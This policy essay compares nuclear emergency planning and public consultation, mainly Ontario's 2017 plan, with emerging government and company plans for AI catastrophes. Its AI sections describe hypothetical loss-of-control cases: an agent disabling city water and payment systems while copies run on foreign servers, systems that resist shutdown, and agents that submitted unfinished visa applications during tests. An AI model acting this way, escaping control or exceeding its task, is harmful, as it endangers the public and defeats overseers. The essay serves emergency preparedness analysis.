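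Reports written after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that many exist mainly to prove that somebody in authority has done something. Accepting an inquiry's recommendations doesn't show that a government can trace a hundred thousand contacts a day, and an unannounced exercise would be better evidence.

### What preparedness costs

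American nuclear operators pay fees to the governments around their plants. In 2016 they paid more than $78 million to states and more than $14 million to local bodies, according to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association. With about 100 reactors, that is $920,000 each. The break-even rule then gives the loss that the plans would have to avoid in each severe accident to be worth the fees:

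| Yearly chance of a severe accident per reactor | Loss the plans must avoid |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 (the record of the world's reactors) | $2.8 billion |
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 estimate) | $18 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $920 billion |

If a life is valued at $10 million, the plans would have to save 276 lives per accident in the first row and about 1,800 in the second. The first figure seems possible at a crowded site, but the second is harder to believe unless the plans also prevent many illnesses or shorten the evacuation. At accident odds of one in a million, almost no plan could justify the fees. The true cost is higher in every row because the fees exclude the operators' own emergency staff, federal spending, and the time of all participants in the full-scale exercises held every two years.

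But counties also use the plans for other emergencies. NEI says that local officials use them more often for these than for problems at the plant, and that the plans help with hurricane planning in the Southeast. After a gunman attacked two military sites in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2015, officials used the local nuclear operator's press centre for about a week. These examples come from an industry group that does not estimate the savings, but under capability-based planning they should count as benefits.

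Planning for a rare hazard also takes attention away from other hazards. PBS (2006) reported that only two of more than 200 American homeland security exercises in 2004 were about hurricanes, and it blamed the focus on terrorism for leaving FEMA unprepared for Katrina. In a county with two emergency planners, the weeks they spend on a reactor exercise leave less time for checking flood pumps. Less time is lost if the exercise includes something they would also need to do in a flood, such as evacuating a nursing home.

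Public alarm is harder to measure. The older residents of Kuroshio who gave up on escaping a 34-metre tsunami show that a frightening scenario can discourage people from protecting themselves, but one town doesn't show how common this is. Alarm becomes more dangerous if it leads officials to order an unnecessary evacuation. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* cites a study of American nursing-home residents in four hurricanes, including Katrina. Evacuation raised their chance of dying within 90 days from 2.7% to 5.3%, or about 26 extra deaths for every 1,000 people moved.

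The evidence on benefits is much thinner. No American reactor has had an accident requiring the full use of its off-site plan since Three Mile Island in 1979, so officials have practiced these plans for decades but almost never used them. The histories of Fukushima, Covid-19 and Katrina show where responses failed, but they don't compare similar places with and without a plan. Researchers could start by comparing how quickly counties just inside and just outside the ten-mile zones evacuate people from floods and storms. If the counties inside are no faster, it will be hard to argue that their nuclear plans help with other disasters.

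## How public comment changes a planning basis

People who live near a reactor usually get a formal say in its emergency plan only when the government revises it. Ontario's 2017 revision drew more than 1,500 submissions, most of them asking the province to plan for an accident as bad as Fukushima. The province kept its reference accident and its main distances but changed other parts of the plan. Comparing the proposals with the final text gives some idea of which requests officials would accept.

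### From discussion paper to decision

A consultation often starts with a discussion paper, in which officials describe the accidents they propose to plan for and the planning zones that would result. They accept comments for a fixed period, sometimes ask outside experts to review them, and then publish a final text. Officials have normally chosen the accidents and calculated the doses before the discussion paper comes out, so a commenter who proposes planning for a different accident is asking them to redo most of the work.

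In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain its final decision. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant comments, and can send a rule back if it doesn't. The agency can answer identical letters with one paragraph, but it must reply separately to a comment that identifies an error in its analysis. Anyone may also petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change a rule, and the commission must give reasons if it refuses.

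In Ontario, ministries covered by the Environmental Bill of Rights must consider comments on certain proposals and explain what effect the comments had. The ministry in charge of the nuclear plan in 2017, Community Safety and Correctional Services, was not covered. It posted its proposal voluntarily, and the Ministry of Energy published the notice on its behalf, according to the Environmental Registry of Ontario (2017). It later published a short list of amendments, though the law did not require it to respond to comments.

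### Ontario's 74 days

In *Supplementary Comments to 18-H6.62*, Stensil (2018), then Greenpeace Canada's senior energy analyst, traces the consultation to a promise that the minister made to three campaign groups in 2013. He argues that the ministry finally acted because Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which runs the Pickering and Darlington stations, feared that more delay could endanger its licence application for Pickering. OPG also lent the ministry its director of emergency management to help with the revision. Stensil concludes that the ministry wasn't independent of the company. The loan gave OPG a role in the revision that no campaign group had, though it doesn't prove that OPG dictated the result.

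In February 2017 the Executive Council of Ontario (2017) set up an advisory group of up to six experts to recommend how the minister should use public comments. The minister appointed the members and could remove them at will. The discussion paper and proposed changes followed on May 15. The government first allowed 60 days for comment, according to MRO Magazine's *Ontario updating nuclear emergency response plan* (2017), and later extended the period to 74 days.

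The registry's final count was 417 comments through its website, 4 by email and 1,177 by mail, or 1,598 in all. Office of the Fire Marshal and Emergency Management's *Emergency Management in Ontario* (2018), a presentation to the federal nuclear regulator, gives a total of 1,568 without explaining the difference:

| Who commented | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Municipal and federal government bodies | 9 |
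| Organisations | 33 |
| Individuals writing their own comments | 440 |
| Individuals using one of two campaign letters | 1,086 |

The campaign letters made up 69% of the total. Many comments on the Environmental Registry of Ontario were also very short, and several repeated the same sentence about protecting the public from "a Fukushima-scale accident". One person asked for a plan "based on a Worst Case scenario" without describing that scenario. Others wanted the province to close its reactors, which an emergency plan couldn't do.

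These comments showed the ministry that many people wanted more protection, but contained little that it could put in a plan. The campaign itself was more specific. The Citizens Environmental Alliance called for a Fukushima-scale release as the reference accident for alerts, evacuation and iodine tablets. It also wanted emergency plans in every municipality and tablets in every school within 100 km of a reactor, and a public review of the planning basis every five years.

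A resident of Inverhuron, just outside the 3 km zone around the Bruce station, worried about whether people there could shelter effectively. Another commenter proposed that the province and OPG install equipment to continuously monitor for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, where water treatment plants draw their water.

The most detailed technical comment on the registry may be the one from Health Canada, the federal health department. It pointed out that the province had modelled only a few days of weather, and that one study had averaged the weather over a whole year, which could hide the high doses people might receive during a short release. It suggested that the highest dose at each distance might be more relevant than the mean. It also said that 10 km might be too small for the evacuation zone, and it saw no solid reason for ending the new contingency zone at 20 km. (The registry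 lists this comment as made on behalf of an individual.)

### What the comments changed

The ministry published the final plan on December 21, 2017. The table compares some of the requests with the rules or proposals they were meant to change and with the final text.

| Request | Who made it | Before | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the zone names in national standards | Health Canada | Contiguous, Primary and Secondary Zones | Automatic Action, Detailed Planning and Ingestion Planning Zones |
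| Explain the zone sizes | Health Canada and the advisory group | Link to the hazard unclear | New annex on the planning basis |
| Review the plan every five years, with public consultation | Campaign groups | No legal requirement | Both required |
| Include iodine tablets in the planning basis | Health Canada | No recommendation on tablets | Tablets included, but no wider home delivery |
| Consider a contingency zone of 50 to 100 km | Health Canada | 20 km | 20 km |
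| Evacuation zone of at least 20 km | Campaign groups | 10 km | 10 km |
| Plan for a Fukushima-scale release | Campaign groups | Detailed planning for smaller accidents | Unchanged |

Public comment did not create the contingency zone, though it may have influenced how the zone was described. The registry lists the zone first among the amendments made in response to comments, expert advice and the ministry's own review, but the discussion paper had already proposed it. The Citizens Environmental Alliance's *Neglecting Southwestern Ontario* (2017) criticised the proposal on June 12, and the Canadian Nuclear Association's *CNA Statement on Ontario Provincial Nuclear Emergency Response Plan (PNERP)* (2017) welcomed it the next day, more than six weeks before comments closed.

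The comments also did not change the contingency zone's size. Stensil quotes the discussion paper as saying that the province had doubled the 10 km distance to provide "a conservative buffer". Health Canada had asked for the size to be linked to the hazard assessment instead. The new annex describes the accident and the dose modelling behind the 10 km zone, but has no calculation showing why the contingency zone should end at 20 km.

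The change on iodine tablets was also smaller than it appears. The discussion paper had left tablets out because they weren't part of the planning basis. Under the final plan, tablets are delivered to homes within 10 km and available on request out to 50 km. The federal regulator had required reactor operators to do both since 2014, so residents gained no new entitlement. Durham Region, which hosts Pickering and Darlington, had asked for home delivery beyond 10 km, and Toronto's council made a similar request that November.

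Federal nuclear safety staff asked for more preparation for the contingency zone, including evacuation plans and response centres outside it. The final plan lists possible alternative centres, which meets part of that request, but officials don't have to write evacuation plans for the zone. The province allocated no extra money to the municipalities that would have to carry out the plan.

The new requirement for five-year reviews is the campaign's clearest success. The groups had asked for a specific procedure, the advisory group also recommended regular reviews, and the ministry could adopt the requirement without changing an accident scenario or buying equipment. But it didn't guarantee a new plan every five years, and the next plan came eight years later, in 2025.

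### Does the plan rest on design-basis accidents?

After Ontario released its new nuclear emergency plan, Greenpeace complained that it was still based mainly on design-basis accidents. Greenpeace's Stensil said that such accidents release little radiation and that other countries were preparing for larger accidents (Ferguson, 2017, *Ontario's long-awaited new nuclear emergency plan falls short, Greenpeace says*).

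The Government of Ontario's own wording supports much of this, since the province called design-basis releases the "main platform for detailed planning". It added measures for severe accidents, but most of the arrangements that take time and money to prepare were designed for smaller accidents.

But the claim is wrong about distance. The province tested the 10 km zone against a severe accident and found no need to evacuate beyond it (see the section on graded planning). Greenpeace had a stronger argument against the province's decision to count only the first of the accident's three releases.

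The advisory group identified the same weakness, finding that the results depended heavily on how much radioactive material the analysts assumed would escape. Some of the analysis also covered only a few weather patterns, or used methods that might not suit longer distances. The group still thought the existing zones were probably large enough for an accident at one reactor, even if nobody managed to limit it, and for an accident at several reactors if safety improvements made after Fukushima worked at least partly. But the zones might have to change if the analysis assumed that several reactors failed and that neither those improvements nor operators' efforts helped.

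This finding is more useful than a general request for larger zones because it identifies the assumption that determines their size. The province could have modelled the worse case before approving the plan. Instead, it sought experts for a new technical study about a week before publishing the plan, and Stensil called this order "ass backward". The study was to cover zone sizes, a wider range of weather, and contamination of drinking water, which the campaign had asked the province to investigate. So the comments on weather and water influenced the new study, which came too late to affect the 2017 plan.

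### The cut-off that Ontario already had

Greenpeace's most persuasive argument used a threshold that the province's own advisers had recommended. In 1996 a panel from the Royal Society of Canada and the Canadian Academy of Engineering advised detailed planning for credible accidents with a probability down to about one in ten million per reactor-year. The panel relied on a 1995 study of the Pickering A reactors, in which some accidents with significant releases had estimated probabilities as low as one in 2.5 billion. Another severe accident, at about one in 10.6 million, was just below the cut-off. The panel saw no need for a larger zone because no severe accident was above the cut-off.

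According to Stensil, a 2014 study of the same reactors put the probability of a large release at 4.7 in a million, or 47 times the cut-off. The two studies may define a large release differently, so the increase since 1995 could be smaller than it looks. Even so, the newer estimate should have led the province to reconsider whether its detailed plans were adequate. Greenpeace found no evidence that it had.

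Stensil accuses the province of loosening the cut-off to one in 100,000. He infers this from the province's reliance on design-basis accidents, since the 2017 planning basis has no numerical cut-off. Under that planning basis, planning should only become less detailed as accidents become less probable. This allowed the ministry to leave the plan unchanged when the estimates changed. If the plan had included the panel's number, residents could have asked why an accident more probable than the cut-off still had no detailed arrangements.

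Broad support had failed to change the plan before. In 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, a provincial working group recommended extending the evacuation zone to 13 km and preparing some measures for a much larger release. The representative of Ontario Hydro, the utility that then ran the reactors, objected to the larger zone. According to Stensil, the cabinet was told in 1993 that the "vast majority" of stakeholders supported the group's recommendations. It was still advised not to include the larger release in the planning basis, partly because of the cost to Ontario Hydro. It was advised to adopt a 13 km zone at two of the stations, but the government lost the 1995 election before the cabinet approved the changes.

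### Where comments go after the 2025 revision

The 2017 plan required future reviews to include consultation with the public and other stakeholders. Stensil reports, however, that the province published its site-specific plan for Pickering in April 2018 without consulting the public. Consultation on site-specific plans matters more under the 2025 plan, which leaves zone sizes to them. Someone could comment on the main plan and still have no say in whether their street is inside a zone.

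The technical review for the 2025 plan was also less independent than the one in 2017, when an advisory group separate from the ministry examined the province's analysis and found several weaknesses. For the 2025 plan, the operators and other experts who developed the new technical study also reviewed and endorsed it. According to the Government of Ontario, detailed planning is still based mainly on design-basis releases.

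People can't comment usefully on a study they haven't seen. In 2015 Durham Region asked for the non-confidential data and studies behind the plans. In 2018 a local councillor asked whether the ministry would publish the study it had just commissioned, and an official replied that the ministry had not considered doing so. It would be better to publish the analysis and the site-specific zones together before comments open, so that residents could see how a different assumption would move the boundary.

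### The petition for a 25-mile zone

In February 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an American group opposed to nuclear power, joined other organisations in petitioning the NRC for larger emergency zones. They asked it to extend the evacuation zone from ten miles to 25, add a zone with lighter requirements out to 50 miles, and extend the food zone from 50 miles to 100. They also wanted emergency exercises to include a natural disaster at the same time as the reactor accident.

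The NRC denied the petition in April 2014 and kept the ten-mile standard. It concluded that the existing zones gave adequate protection and that officials could extend protective actions beyond ten miles if an accident required it.

The petition was specific about the reference accident, distances and arrangements it wanted, but it asked the NRC to abandon the assumption behind the ten-mile zone, which is that responders can expand a detailed plan when they need to. The NRC responded by restating that assumption. The petitioners would have had a stronger case with evidence from exercises, for example that a county could not find enough drivers or hospital beds for an evacuation to 15 miles. Evidence that Fukushima's evacuation went beyond ten miles was easier to answer, because the NRC could point out that Japanese officials had extended it.

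### Comments on the 2026 proposal

Pressure for a smaller zone has since had more success. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule that would allow zones as small as two miles for large reactors. It gave the public 45 days to comment, compared with 74 in Ontario. Emergency planning is only one of 17 areas in the proposal, which also covers construction, fuel and licence renewal. A county emergency office would have had to find and analyse the parts that affect it within those 45 days.

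The NRC also invited comments on the draft guide that contains the frequency thresholds for classifying accidents. A comment on the guide may have less legal force than one on the rule, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally doesn't require public comment on guidance. An agency can still answer such comments, but a state that objects to a threshold would do well to explain how the threshold affects the rule, for instance by identifying an accident it would exclude and showing how that would shrink the planning zone.

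The NRC had not issued a final rule by early October 2026, so it was too soon to compare the text before and after public comment. Industry, state governments and critics of the proposal may all claim to have influenced the result. The final rule will be a better test of their influence, particularly if the NRC changes the two-mile lower limit or adds requirements for people outside the zone.

### Comments on AI rules

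Drafts of AI rules allow a similar comparison, although they mostly set out which risks developers should manage and don't create emergency plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The first draft listed six types of systemic risk, including loss of control and large-scale discrimination. The third draft reduced the main list to four: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Civil rights groups objected to dropping discrimination, but the final code of July 2025 kept the same four.

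Loss of control therefore stayed in the code even though no such accident had been recorded. The drafts don't show whose comments were responsible, and the drafters may have intended all along to keep it. The code's focus on large-scale harm probably helped it stay.

In July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its guidance on preventing people from using AI for serious harm, such as developing biological weapons. In the debate over openly released models, some researchers and developers had argued for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do with other tools. The second draft, published in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk and added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber attacks. The institute could include marginal risk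 in its guidance as a specific test, which it could not have done with a general warning about catastrophe.

### Comments that officials can act on

In these cases, officials were most willing to accept requests for a particular procedure, definition or explanation. They were much less willing to change the reference accident or the size of a zone, even when Health Canada asked them to consider it, so officials may reject even a specific comment. Cost is one likely reason for their reluctance, since a five-year review is much cheaper than preparing to evacuate an area four times as large.

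A comment on the planning basis is more likely to succeed if it names the scenario, the threshold that should trigger a change, the evidence, and the arrangement to add. For example, a resident of Pickering could have asked the province to model all three releases from the station blackout, using a full year of daily weather. The resident could also have asked that, if a five-year-old more than 10 km away could receive 100 mSv in any run, the province arrange transport and reception centres for people out to that distance. As evidence, the resident could have cited Health Canada's criticism of the weather data and the advisory group's finding about accidents at several reactors.

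The province might still have refused, but it would have had to defend its choice of one release and nine days of weather, and other residents could have checked its answer against the model. The 1,086 people who signed campaign letters could have supported the same request, which would have shown the ministry how many people wanted a change and which change they wanted.

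## Where AI catastrophes stand in emergency plans today

Few governments have said which AI incidents, if any, their emergency plans should handle. As a result, people who worry about an AI catastrophe usually have no published scenario to argue about, unlike Ontario's residents, who had one for a nuclear accident.

Suppose an AI agent shuts down the payment systems and water pumps of several cities, while copies of it keep running on rented servers in three countries. Officials would have to get water and cash to people, much as they would after a storm or an ordinary cyber attack. They would also have to find and stop the copies, which few emergency managers have practised. Existing plans cover much of the relief work, but China, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia don't appear to have published detailed plans for stopping such an agent.

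Some governments require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these requirements don't set out how the authorities should respond. At an American nuclear plant, operators have half an hour to declare an emergency and notify the authorities, and the emergency plan covers what the authorities do next.

### China's list and the TC260 guide

In February 2025 China included "artificial intelligence security" in its National Emergency Response Plan, on a list of areas for "mass monitoring and prevention" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The other items on the list support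 that reading, but "AI security" could also cover a leaked database. A planning basis would need the size and timing of the incidents, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

More detail comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In September 2025 it issued an emergency response guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, borrowed from an existing national standard, and four levels of severity. It then follows the four phases that China's Emergency Response Law applies to natural disasters and epidemics:

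- **Prevention and preparedness:** the company invests in its response before anything goes wrong.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** it watches continuously for signs of an emergency, preferably with automated checks on what users put into the model and what comes out.
- **Response and rescue:** it acts quickly on any emergency it finds.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** it reviews how well it responded.

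The guide covers AI-generated cyber attacks and tampering with models, among many other concerns. Zhang and colleagues point to a different TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. That framework is non-binding and sets out general principles. They conclude that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and security flaws, and that much of the technical work on emergency response is unfinished.

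Zhang and colleagues would have regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities and set up direct lines between developers and the government. If an AI system escapes control, they suggest that cloud companies watch for copies and cut off the hardware it needs. Somebody would still have to decide who gives a cloud company that order, and on what evidence. They say little about this because their paper is mostly about prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Emergency planners also need measures for when prevention fails.

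Chinese officials faced a small test in early 2026, when companies and local governments in China rapidly adopted an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or production data. Regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it and shut it down if it misbehaved. This shows that Chinese officials can react quickly to a risky AI product, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle a system that resisted being shut down.

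### American cyber plans and the Super Intelligence Force

The closest thing to a federal plan for AI catastrophes in the United States is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a draft update in December 2024, and Matthews still called it a draft in November 2026 in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The draft includes a scale from white (insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives). In a major incident, a special group would coordinate the federal agencies. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, and CISA would give victims technical help.

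An attack that stopped the water pumps of several cities could well rate black, whether a person or an AI agent launched it. The plan looks less suited to an AI agent that its developer has lost track of. There might be no attacker to arrest, and the most useful step might be a quick order to a cloud company. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, health agencies would handle most of the response.

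CISA also ran the government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the agency's general playbooks for cyber incidents. This work mostly treats AI as one more kind of software that can be attacked or misused. A June 2026 executive order with a similar emphasis directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of federal systems and to make AI security tools easier to obtain, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

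An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June goes further. It calls for wargames and tabletop exercises on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis, and for "preparedness plans" for how the government would respond to particular scenarios. Such plans would be close to a planning basis, but the amendment is only proposed and has no legal force.

President Trump announced the newest federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The force has 120 days to report, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027.

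At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also set up a committee on reporting and response, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary.

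For now, officials are improvising their responses to AI incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says that after Anthropic's agents submitted unfinished visa applications to the State Department during tests, the government told the company to help those affected patch their systems. Contacting the company directly can be enough when it is known and cooperative and nobody is in danger.

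State governors may already have stronger powers than the federal plans suggest. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The libertarian institute worries that governors will use those powers on AI too readily, so it wants states to require objective, verifiable findings before a governor can declare an AI emergency, and to limit the scope and duration of the powers. It recommends setting these limits now because several states restricted their governors' powers only after Covid-19, when the argument had become partisan.

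Clear triggers would also help emergency planners, who would know in advance what evidence to collect. But legal power is only part of a response. A governor who can take over a data centre still needs to know which one, and what will stop working when it shuts down.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

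Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its text is nearly identical, according to Zhang and colleagues, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

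California's definition of catastrophe helps determine which risks a company has to manage, but planners can't use it to decide how large a response to prepare because it sets a minimum and no maximum. An incident that injures 51 people and one that kills 51 million both qualify. The law also doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to write a plan for what it will do when it receives a report.

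The deadlines are also long by the standards of nuclear planning. A reactor's operators have half an hour, compared with 24 hours for an AI developer. A developer could call sooner, and probably would if cities were losing their water. But nuclear regulators set their deadline to leave time for sheltering and evacuation, and nobody has worked out how quickly an AI warning would have to arrive to be useful. California has the reports sent to an emergency office, which may help because its staff will see smaller incidents and can learn how quickly they develop.

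### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. A company that signs the code has two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" once it knows its model was involved, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadlines for reporting deaths and other serious harms are longer, up to 15 days. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

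Companies that sign the code define capability tiers for their models, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they will reach it. Governments could use those estimates to decide when a response has to be ready. The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That would be useful in an emergency, but the Act doesn't specify who would find copies already running elsewhere.

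Britain's 2026 National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, so it has no reasonable worst-case scenario for loss of control over AI, as it does for power failures, cyber attacks and pandemics. If an AI system caused a power failure, British responders would use the same arrangements as for any other power failure. That is sensible for relief work, but those arrangements don't assign anyone to stop the AI system from causing another failure.

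The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers broad powers to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting supplies of money, water or energy. The emergency must be under way or about to occur. An attack on several cities' water supplies would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a model that had copied itself onto foreign servers but had not yet harmed anyone, and British regulations could do little about servers abroad.

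Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 says the government is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and considering how AI harms fit into the national crisis management framework. That framework, which assigns a lead minister and a coordinating body to each listed hazard, does not list AI.

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on disaster risks, argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that officials would probably treat an AI emergency as a cyber incident. Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. The cyber minister would still be in charge, and the companies and experts who could diagnose the problem might not be involved.

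Grundy and Sadler's argument is strongest for biology. An AI agent that spreads by breaking into computers is a cyber incident under the existing definition, although one that pays for its servers might not be. They want AI listed as a separate hazard, with a plan that names who can order a service to be paused or rolled back. They also want the government to meet and run exercises with AI developers and data centre operators before a crisis. Most of these measures are cheap enough to justify even if a catastrophe is unlikely. The National AI Plan promised an evaluation, which is much less than they ask for.

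Grundy and Sadler also write that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That is true if an entry on a list and a guide for companies count as a plan. But China may not have one either under the stricter standard they set for Australia, which calls for named decision-makers and rehearsed steps.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent that escaped in one country could attack computers in another, and the victims might mistake this for a deliberate attack. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI".

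The channel was still under development in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement will define an "incident" and who will staff each end. Duty officers would need to know both. They won't call about an agent that has merely gone missing if the definition is too narrow, and officials may start to ignore calls if it is too broad.

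Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a working channel between the two countries would only pass on warnings, so each would still need its own plan for acting on them.

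### What AI companies rehearse and promise

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely such event was a cyber attack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they are even roughly right, the probability of such an event is far higher than any cut-off frequency used in nuclear safety. But the insiders are unnamed, and they may not all have meant the same thing by a major event.

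OpenAI told Curi that its teams run preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and that these scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". This reveals little about how likely OpenAI thinks they are, since a county planner could say the same about a reactor accident. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, the executives' planning was mainly about politics. They expected the public to turn against AI and Congress to try to restrict it, and they were racing to educate members of Congress in order to shape the resulting laws. A company might reasonably do this, but it wouldn't restore a water supply. The companies may also rehearse the technical response, and OpenAI's description of its exercises is broad enough to include that.

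AI companies' published commitments mostly cover what happens before an emergency. Zhang and colleagues count 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. A typical framework specifies a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place once a model reaches it. In nuclear terms, this is closer to a design basis than a planning basis, because it doesn't cover what happens to the public if the safeguards fail.

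Some frameworks include steps that would matter in an emergency. Google DeepMind says it will share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level. Companies can also cut off access to their own models, as Google did in February 2024 with Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after a much less serious problem. Cutting off access doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

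Companies can also withdraw their promises or fail to keep them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework had not done so. California's law now makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but they can still revise those frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million, while the law's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion.

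### Who has planned for what

The table is current as of late November 2026. "Level of planning" covers only preparations already made, so a power that a government could use in an emergency appears under "Legal force" instead.

| Jurisdiction or company | Scenario named | Level of planning | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, national plan | "AI security" incidents | Entry on a list of hazards | Official government plan |
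| China, TC260 guide | Ten categories, including AI-generated cyber attacks | Four-phase procedure for companies | Guidance |
| United States, federal | Severe cyber attacks, whatever the cause | Cyber response plan; AI response under study | Government policy; company accord voluntary |
| California | Harm to over 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyber attacks, crime or loss of control | Company frameworks and incident reports | Binding since January 2026 |
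| New York | Nearly the same as California | Company frameworks and incident reports | Binding from January 2027 |
| European Union | Loss of control, cyber attacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Company frameworks and incident reports | Reporting duty binding; code voluntary |
| United Kingdom | None for sudden AI emergencies; AI is a chronic risk | General plans for blackouts, pandemics and similar events | General emergency powers |
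| Australia | "Any potential AI-related incident" | General crisis framework; fit with AI under evaluation | Government policy |
| US–China channel | "AI incidents", not yet defined | Under development | Political agreement |
| OpenAI | A range of scenarios, not published | Internal exercises | None for the exercises |
| Companies with safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Safeguards before release, some notification of governments | Voluntary, but enforceable in California for large developers |

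## Choosing credible scenarios for AI emergencies

A county planner who wants to add AI to the list of hazards can't copy a scenario from a national plan, because hardly any government has published one for AI. The planner has to decide how an AI system might cause harm, how much and how quickly, and then defend those choices to some readers who consider the scenario science fiction and others who expect it within a year.

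### How AI differs from a reactor

AI incidents have no stable frequency, partly because developers replace their models within months. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a serious accident is below one in ten, a developer would need about 28 years without one.

Rapid change also makes plans go out of date. Ontario took eight years to replace its 2017 nuclear plan, and an AI developer may release dozens of models in that time. A planner could instead review the plan when certain events occur, such as a model first passing a test of copying itself to another computer.

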